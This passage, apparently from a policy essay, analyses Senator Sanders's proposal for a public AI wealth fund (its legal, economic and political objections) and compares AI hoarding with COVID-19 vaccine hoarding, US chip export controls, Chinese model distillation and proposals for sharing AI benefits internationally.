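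Owning half of every competitor also gives the fund less reason to favor competition. If Anthropic cuts its prices and takes $1 billion of profit from OpenAI, the fund gains $500 million on one holding and loses $500 million on the other, so it has no financial reason to want the price cut, although customers do. The bill therefore forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, how rival companies compete.

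This ban could also block some of the most useful safety measures. One is the wait Amodei proposes before a lab uses a much stronger model to build its successor. A lab that waited alone would risk falling behind, so the commission would need to impose the delay on all the labs. But the timing of new models is part of how labs compete, so a court might well call a common delay illegal coordination. Congress would have to require the delay by law, which it could do without a public stake in the labs.

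### Whether Congress can take the shares

The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair payment. The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the bill would do this. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, a Supreme Court case in which New York made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for cable television equipment. The court held that even this was a taking. Somin adds that if Congress could avoid paying by calling a seizure a tax, it could seize a house and call that a tax payable in land.

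Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds. The court regarded shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think company shares qualify too.

The oyster case answers only part of Somin's objection. It supports a tax paid in goods, but the shells did not give Maryland votes or half-ownership in any business. Sanders has said that he wants control as well as money, which makes the bill look less like an ordinary tax. In the bill's favor, the government would receive newly created shares rather than take existing ones from their owners. A court might give that distinction little weight, since the owners would lose half the value either way. The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might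 challenge the law.

If they won, the government would have to pay for the shares, and most of the benefit would disappear. Borrowing $7 trillion at 4 per cent would cost $280 billion a year in interest. That would leave $70 billion of the $350 billion payout, or about $206 a person.

Sanders also relies on the moral argument for an AI dividend, that companies built their models from other people's work without permission. Somin answers that nearly every product depends on earlier people's knowledge, and that writers whose work a company copied illegally should sue for damages. He is right that the fund would be a poor way to compensate them, because a novelist whose books trained a model would get the same payment as someone who had written nothing. But the fund addresses a different complaint, since lawsuits can't repay the public for material that companies were legally free to use.

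### What investors would do

Companies would pay the bill's tax in shares, and the $200 million threshold only determines which companies have to pay. R Street is therefore mistaken in saying that the bill would tax companies' receipts and leave them with less money to reinvest. An existing data centre would have as much cash after the tax as before.

The compulsory stake could discourage investment in new companies. A start-up that needs $100 million and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $1.5 billion would return $150 million to investors on average. If the fund will take half of any successful company, the expected return falls to $75 million, less than they put in, so they won't invest. If a start-up had already grown to be worth $5 billion, the sale that took its AI receipts past $200 million would cost its owners $2.5 billion.

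Congress could avoid this problem by sharing the costs, as Norway does with oil. If the fund put up half of the start-up's $100 million, private investors would pay $50 million for an expected $75 million, so they would go ahead. But the public would then lose money on the nine start-ups in ten that fail, and Sanders has promised that it won't.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that companies could plan around a clear law more easily than around private bargains with a president. They point to the government orders that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in 2026. Investors value predictable rules, but under this law they would still lose half their shares. Companies might also doubt that Congress would stop at 50 per cent, which is the usual problem with a one-off levy.

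R Street also sees a contradiction in Sanders's plans. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe. A short ban might raise the profits of existing data centres by making computing scarce, but a long one would hold back the growth that Sanders relies on for larger payments.

### Whether companies would leave

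An American company could not escape the tax just by moving its legal headquarters to Ireland. The bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company that already did substantial business in its new home country would be exempt from this rule.

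These rules apply to companies that move abroad, so they can't stop an engineer from leaving OpenAI to start a lab in London. The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership", which might include a foreign lab with American customers, but the United States would find it very hard to make Moonshot in Beijing issue shares to the Treasury. If American companies lost customers to such rivals, the fund would shrink too. R Street warns that China would take the lead in AI. The risk is greatest for labs that depend on raising new money, and smaller for NVIDIA, which pays for its investments out of its large profits.

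### A government that owns what it regulates

A government that owned half of the AI industry would have much more reason to regulate it lightly than one with a 5 per cent stake. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims, argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that such a government would want to remove rules that hold the companies back. R Street expects the pressure to peak before elections, when a president would want voters to receive a large payment.

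The size of that pressure depends on the rule. If a safety decision cut one company's value by $100 billion, the fund would lose $50 billion and each person's yearly payment would fall by about $7, which few voters would notice. A law that cut the value of the whole industry by a fifth would reduce each payment by about $206, so a family of four would lose more than $800 a year. The conflict would therefore be worst for broad rules that affect every company, and only a government can make those rules.

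Public ownership could also give politicians a reason to be careful. Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar, warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the government for failing to use its shares to prevent it, though he presents this as a reason politicians might refuse to let the government own shares at all.

If lenders expected the kind of rescue that Senator Warren fears, they would also lend too freely. The bill bars the fund from paying for rescues, but Congress could use other money. R Street compares this with the government-sponsored mortgage companies, which the government rescued even though their bonds stated plainly that the United States did not guarantee them. The American Action Forum adds that a government shareholder might protect the companies it owns from new competitors.

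Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, answer that governments in Europe and Asia often own parts of important companies, including Volkswagen and Renault, and use their shares to keep jobs at home. They also mention that the Trump administration's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel is now worth five times what the government paid. One lucky purchase during a chip boom is weak evidence that governments invest well. The European examples are better evidence that public ownership can coexist with a market economy, though saving factory jobs is easier than restraining a technology while depending on its profits.

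Avi-Yonah would put more weight on control than on income. He favours a *golden share*, a special share that lets a government veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. The United States has one in U.S. Steel. A golden share in each leading lab could let the government block a dangerous release, and because the share would pay no dividend, no voter would lose money when the government used it. It would not spread the wealth, but the government could do that by holding ordinary shares without votes or by taxing the companies. Separating the two tasks seems safer than making one commission responsible both for restraining AI companies and for a fund that loses value when it restrains them.

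### Surveillance and political control

David Sacks, who had recently left as President Trump's chief AI adviser, objected that public ownership would give the government a tool for controlling people. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he predicted a government in charge of AI could watch Americans, rewrite history and give benefits only to people who behaved as it wished. He compared this to the Chinese Communist Party's "social credit" system. Sacks blamed AI executives for frightening the public with talk of lost jobs, and joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on them.

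The bill gives the commission votes and board seats but no access to users' conversations. The commission must include a privacy expert and publish its votes every three months. But directors can replace a chief executive and change a company's policies, so a commission that controlled the board could choose people willing to share data with the police or make a chatbot favour the government. The five public goals don't include privacy or free speech. Congress could add them and forbid the commission from interfering with models' answers to users.

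Somin asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want someone like Trump to control the AI industry, which is a fair test for any law that creates a new power. Sanders could ask in return whether a few billionaires should have the same power without elections. Private owners can also bias a chatbot or hand over data, but their customers can switch to a competitor. That protection would be much weaker if one commission controlled the boards of all the large American developers. Non-voting shares would remove most of Sacks's objection, but they wouldn't give the public the control that Sanders wants.

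### What Americans told pollsters

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Verasight, a polling company, ran the survey itself and questioned 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June.

The company randomly gave people one of two versions of the question. The 69 per cent comes from the version that didn't mention Sanders, in which 82 per cent of Democrats, 77 per cent of independents and 59 per cent of Republicans supported the proposal. When the question named him, overall support was 64 per cent and Republican support was 48 per cent. The margin of error for the whole sample was 2.8 percentage points, but only about half of the sample saw each version, so the overall drop of five points could be due to chance.

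The question's wording probably increased support for the proposal. It described a fund "owned by the American public", which sounds better than one run by a commission that politicians appoint, and Verasight's account mentions no cost or counterargument. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, also cites survey wording as a reason for caution. People could well answer differently if they heard that their pension might lose money, or that the payment might be $180 instead of $1,030.

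Other answers in the survey suggest that distrust of AI companies explains some of the support. Only 9 per cent of respondents thought the companies' proposals for regulation were sincere attempts to protect the public. When Verasight asked who should make the final decision in a dispute over AI safety, 49 per cent chose the government and 15 per cent the companies.

### The bill's prospects and the industry's election money

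The bill has little support in Congress despite its popularity. It had no co-sponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Munis judged it unlikely to become law. Sam Altman had asked to meet Sanders earlier that month, and told him that he agreed with public ownership but not with a 50 per cent stake. Sanders dismissed offers of around 5 per cent as an attempt to "buy off the public". If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

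Sanders says AI companies hold "a gun at our heads" because they can spend huge sums to defeat any candidate who favours regulation. The largest group trying to do so is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, organisations that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker, shows the network raised $80.8 million for the 2026 elections and had spent $37.6 million of it on 50 contests. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million.

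The network's main goal is a single federal law on AI that would override stricter state laws, and its money was not aimed at redistribution as such. Other AI money supported regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that by late June, groups that favoured stricter safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. It places Anthropic on the side of stricter rules and OpenAI on the opposing side.

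The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found the two main networks spent $21.3 million on his race. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, so the rival network, Public First, must have spent about $13 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

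AI industry groups that oppose regulation did badly in the general election in November. One of them, Leading the Future, spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, as did most of the Republicans AI groups supported, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

These results show that AI money can't reliably decide who wins, but Sanders is also complaining about the fear it creates. If a senator decided not to co-sponsor his bill because of what happened to Bores, the spending records wouldn't show it. Leading the Future's $80.8 million is about one dollar for every $87,000 of shares that Sanders wants to take, so the companies could also spend far more if the bill came close to passing.

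## Hoarding by countries, from COVID-19 vaccines to AI

Senator Sanders's fund would pay each American about $1,030 a year and people in other countries nothing. If it split the same $350 billion among all eight billion people, each would get $44. Few politicians would ask their voters to accept the smaller payment, and the Alaskan, Norwegian and South Korean funds also share their gains only within their own borders. Russell named countries among the possible hoarders of AI. The COVID-19 pandemic is a recent example of how governments behave when something valuable is scarce and their own citizens want it first.

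### How rich countries got the first vaccines

Governments began ordering vaccines in 2020, before anyone knew which ones would work. So and Woo (2020), in *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access*, counted orders for 7.48 billion doses by mid-November. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved 51 per cent of those doses. Canada had reserved enough to vaccinate its people several times over.

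Ordering from several vaccine makers was sensible insurance in case some vaccines failed, and the advance payments helped companies build factories. But most of the leading vaccines worked, so the countries that ordered first had rights to far more doses than they needed.

Governments also kept doses at home. The United States used a wartime production law to make suppliers fill its orders first. By spring 2021 it was holding millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not approved. The European Union required exporters to get permission, and Italy stopped 250,000 doses from going to Australia. India, until then a major exporter, suspended most shipments for about eight months from spring 2021, when a wave of infections overwhelmed its hospitals.

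### What COVAX promised and delivered

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine funding bodies, Gavi and CEPI, had set up a pool called COVAX to prevent this. Richer countries would buy vaccines through it with their own money, and donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer countries. COVAX would order many different vaccines and share out the ones that worked, until every country had enough for 20 per cent of its people.

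COVAX pooled countries' vaccine orders as a form of insurance. If ten countries each back a different vaccine and half the vaccines fail, five countries get nothing, whereas pooling their orders would give all ten half of what they wanted. But a rich country could insure itself by ordering from six makers at once, so it had little reason to wait its turn in the pool. Most rich countries made their own deals and treated COVAX as a charity.

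COVAX had raised only $2.4 billion by the end of 2020, and it was late to order. Its first doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It had also relied on an Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute, for much of its early supply, and lost that supply when India stopped exporting vaccines. Donations from rich countries filled part of the gap, but many of the doses arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

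COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX shipped its billionth dose on 15 January 2022 and had delivered almost 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

### How many people died because of the delay

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries, then reran it with different numbers of vaccinations. It estimated that about 157,000 more people would have lived if every country had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20 per cent of the population by the end of 2021, and about 599,000 more if every country had reached the WHO's 40 per cent target. These estimates assume that the extra doses existed, so they include deaths caused by too little supply as well as by unfair sharing.

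In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing on the COVID-19 pandemic*, Moore and colleagues (2022) simulated what would have happened in 152 countries if the doses manufacturers actually made had been shared according to need instead of wealth. In the model, this prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 3.8 million if rich countries also kept measures such as social distancing for longer.

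The 1.3 million figure is the better estimate of the harm hoarding caused, but it is probably too high. Clinics in many poor countries lacked the staff and refrigerators to give so many injections so quickly, and some people would have refused them.

### Patents, know-how and factories

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. Drug companies and several European governments replied that other manufacturers were held back by a lack of skill and equipment rather than by these rules, and that a waiver would discourage research for the next pandemic. The United States backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021. The compromise reached in June 2022 let developing countries override vaccine patents for five years, but left out treatments and did not require anyone to share know-how. By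 then the world had more vaccine than it could use, and Aspen, a South African company licensed to make and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, had received no orders for it.

In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which unintentionally tested how much patents alone kept others from making its vaccine. Moderna didn't teach anyone how to make it, so Afrigen, a company in Cape Town working with the WHO, had to work out the process from public information. Afrigen produced a laboratory-scale copy in early 2022, about sixteen months after Moderna's promise, and still needed clinical trials and a factory.

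AstraZeneca did share its know-how, under an agreement it signed with the Serum Institute of India in June 2020. The Serum Institute was supplying doses by January 2021. It already made more vaccine doses than any other company, so a newcomer would have taken longer. As with Bell's transistor courses, instruction from the inventor seems to have mattered more than the right to copy. Patents are a bigger obstacle for pills, which a generic manufacturer can often make without the inventor's help.

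A shortage of factory capacity limited vaccine supply the most in the first year. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year would be worth $576 to $989 per course to the world, many times what governments were paying. Manufacturers earned only the price, so they had too little reason to build that capacity. Governments could have paid for it, and the additional doses would have made hoarding less tempting.

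An open-weight AI model is easier to share than a vaccine patent, because the file contains the know-how in usable form and anyone with suitable chips can run it. But AI also needs computing power, which is even more concentrated than vaccine production was. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China had 15 per cent. Their list covered only a fraction of the world's total, but researchers at Oxford also found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

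### American limits on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the limits for NVIDIA's H200, a powerful chip that is no longer among the leading ones. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies and charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips shipped to China through the United States.

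The US conditions on chip exports to China resemble the vaccine rules of 2021. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and chip factories may not divert capacity from American customers to fill Chinese orders.

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and then stopped shipping them without saying why. China's own government was holding up imports because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

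Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the American agency that runs the controls, restated that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branches. This requirement did not stop a Chinese company from using somebody else's chips in Malaysia over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes American concern about Megaspeed, a buyer that made $12 billion in deals with NVIDIA for chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

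The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a lot of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

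"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places, which is enough to serve customers but makes it awkward to train one very large model.

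The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 610 million people. The American government sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these countries if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian one can, and Indonesians may get access to AI while the income from it goes abroad.

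Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. They left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### The security case and the reply

A rival could use AI chips against the country that supplied them, which is much less of a concern with vaccines. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent uses such as cyber-espionage, disinformation and more effective weapons of mass destruction. Chips are practical to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. The US export controls do seem to hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

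Critics reply that a shortage gives China more reason to build its own chip industry, and that once it has one, the United States would lose its leverage. The chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing is already accepting slower progress in order to become independent later. The controls also affect people who pose no threat. Johnson notes that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Sudan, where most people are very poor and companies are unlikely to be able to train an advanced model.

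The rivalry itself is also dangerous. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They expected practical countermeasures to bring that risk below 10 per cent, but not to do the same for the risks from weapons and cyberattacks or from inequality and unemployment. Their answers therefore support both sides of the argument.

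The security case for restricting chips is strongest for large training clusters that a rival's armed forces could use. It is much weaker for ordinary uses of AI, which a supplier can offer through the cloud while monitoring for abuse. The threshold of 760 chips roughly follows this distinction, but the licences for Brazil and its four neighbours on the list do not, and their effect will depend on how quickly officials approve honest buyers. The 25 per cent tariff is hard to explain on security grounds, since taxing a chip does not make it less dangerous.

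### Distillation and China's free models

Chinese developers can also learn from American models without owning American chips. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer gets some of the stronger model's skill without repeating all the research behind it.

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale. The agencies' joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) says the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams and hid their locations through networks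 of middlemen called "transfer stations". The agencies accept that this technique, known as distillation, is legitimate, but object that these companies broke the developers' terms of use and made copying the core of their strategy.

PC Gamer reported that China's embassy had called a similar White House claim in April "pure slander". The American agencies say distillation lets the companies develop advanced models much faster and for less money.

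The volume of copying does not show how large this advantage is, because worked solutions to hard problems can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text. Ten billion tokens would cost $100,000 at $10 per million and would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but they could still matter a great deal.

American developers have a fair complaint if customers broke a contract, though they have themselves used other people's writing without paying for it. Distillation can also reduce hoarding, which neither government emphasises. Several of the accused companies publish their models' parameters, so a university in Nairobi can get skills that began in an expensive American product for the price of running the model. In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's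 Qwen.

If American labs learn to block distillation, these free models may fall more than a few months behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, similarly predicted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their best work once they no longer need to win users from American rivals, and countries that rely on it have no contract requiring them to continue.

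### If cheap labour stops being an advantage

Japan, South Korea and China grew rich partly by exporting goods made by low-wage workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could close this route to poorer countries and even reverse some of the progress they have made.

Suppose a shirt takes an hour of work. A worker in a poor country earns $1 an hour and shipping costs $2, so the shirt reaches a rich country for $3, ignoring materials. A worker in the rich country would cost $20. If a machine in the rich country can make the shirt for $2.50, the poor country keeps the business only if its wage falls to 50 cents, even though its workers are as productive as before.

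Korinek and Stiglitz describe two other ways poorer countries could lose. New technology may use fewer raw materials, which would lower the price of what many of them export. And if a few companies dominate AI, customers everywhere will pay inflated prices, and the profits will go to owners in a few rich countries. The world would still be richer overall, so the winners could compensate the losers and remain better off. A national government can tax the winners among its citizens to compensate the losers, but there is no world government to do this between countries.

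Growing richer through low-wage manufacturing was already becoming harder. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 2016 that developing countries were losing factory jobs at much lower incomes than today's rich countries did. Replacing garment workers would also take robots, so countries that export office work may feel the effect of AI sooner. Other research suggests that the shock to poorer countries may be slower. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites studies showing that exposure to AI and readiness to use it differ sharply between richer and poorer countries. One, by the International Monetary Fund in 2024, estimated that 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 26 per cent in low-income countries.

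AI could also supply skills that poor countries lack. A clinic with one nurse and no doctor gains more from a good AI medical assistant than a London hospital does. This would improve people's lives considerably, but the country would still need something to sell abroad to pay for medicines, fuel and computing.

### Proposals for sharing across borders

The United Nations has made more progress on discussion than on funding. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue, neither of which distributes funds or computing. Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries with skills, data and computing. His $3 billion target for the fund equals a little over four days of NVIDIA's profit.

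| Scheme | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI (UN) | $3 billion | Target |
| Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali in 2025 | $60 billion | Target, from public and private sources |
| AI for Development (United Arab Emirates), for Africa | $1 billion | Pledged in 2025 |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI launched in Paris | $400 million | Committed in 2025, with a goal of $2.5 billion |
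| AI for Development (Britain, Canada and others) | about $100 million | Announced in 2023 |

The three sums that donors have pledged or committed come to about $1.5 billion, and not all of it is for poorer countries.

Pooled computing already works among rich countries. The EU paid for half of the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, and a group of European countries paid for the rest and receive computing time in proportion to their contributions. A country that can't contribute would get nothing under this arrangement, so a worldwide version would need donors to buy shares for poorer members, as they bought doses through COVAX. It would also need to own its chips, or hold firm contracts for them, before a shortage began. Under the new American rule, a pool in Indonesia would need a licence to import the chips.

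Under the WHO's Pandemic Agreement of 2025, vaccine makers that join its sharing system would set aside 20 per cent of their production for the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free, though governments left the details to later negotiations. Owners of large AI data centres could make a similar promise. If the owner of 200,000 chips set aside 2 per cent, or 4,000 chips, they would supply 35 million chip-hours a year, thirty-five times Voltage Park's gift to American researchers. Because the chips would stay where they are, the owner could screen users and cut off anyone who misused them, which answers much of the security objection.

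An international windfall fund would share income instead. A company that signed the windfall clause and earned 5 per cent of world output would owe about $971 billion a year. That would come to about $1,200 for each of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, more than a year's income for most of them. But no leading developer has signed, and at today's profits the fund would receive very little.

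Governments could tax the profits that AI companies make today. In 2021, about 140 countries agreed on a plan to let governments tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals in the countries where their customers are. The plan covers a quarter of any profit above 10 per cent of revenue. If NVIDIA kept earning at its latest quarterly rate, its customers' countries could tax about $54 billion of its profit a year, and a 20 per cent tax would raise nearly $11 billion. Most of that revenue would go to countries that buy a lot of computing, so the poorest would get little unless governments changed the formula. The treaty needed to carry out the plan can't take effect without the United States, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force there.
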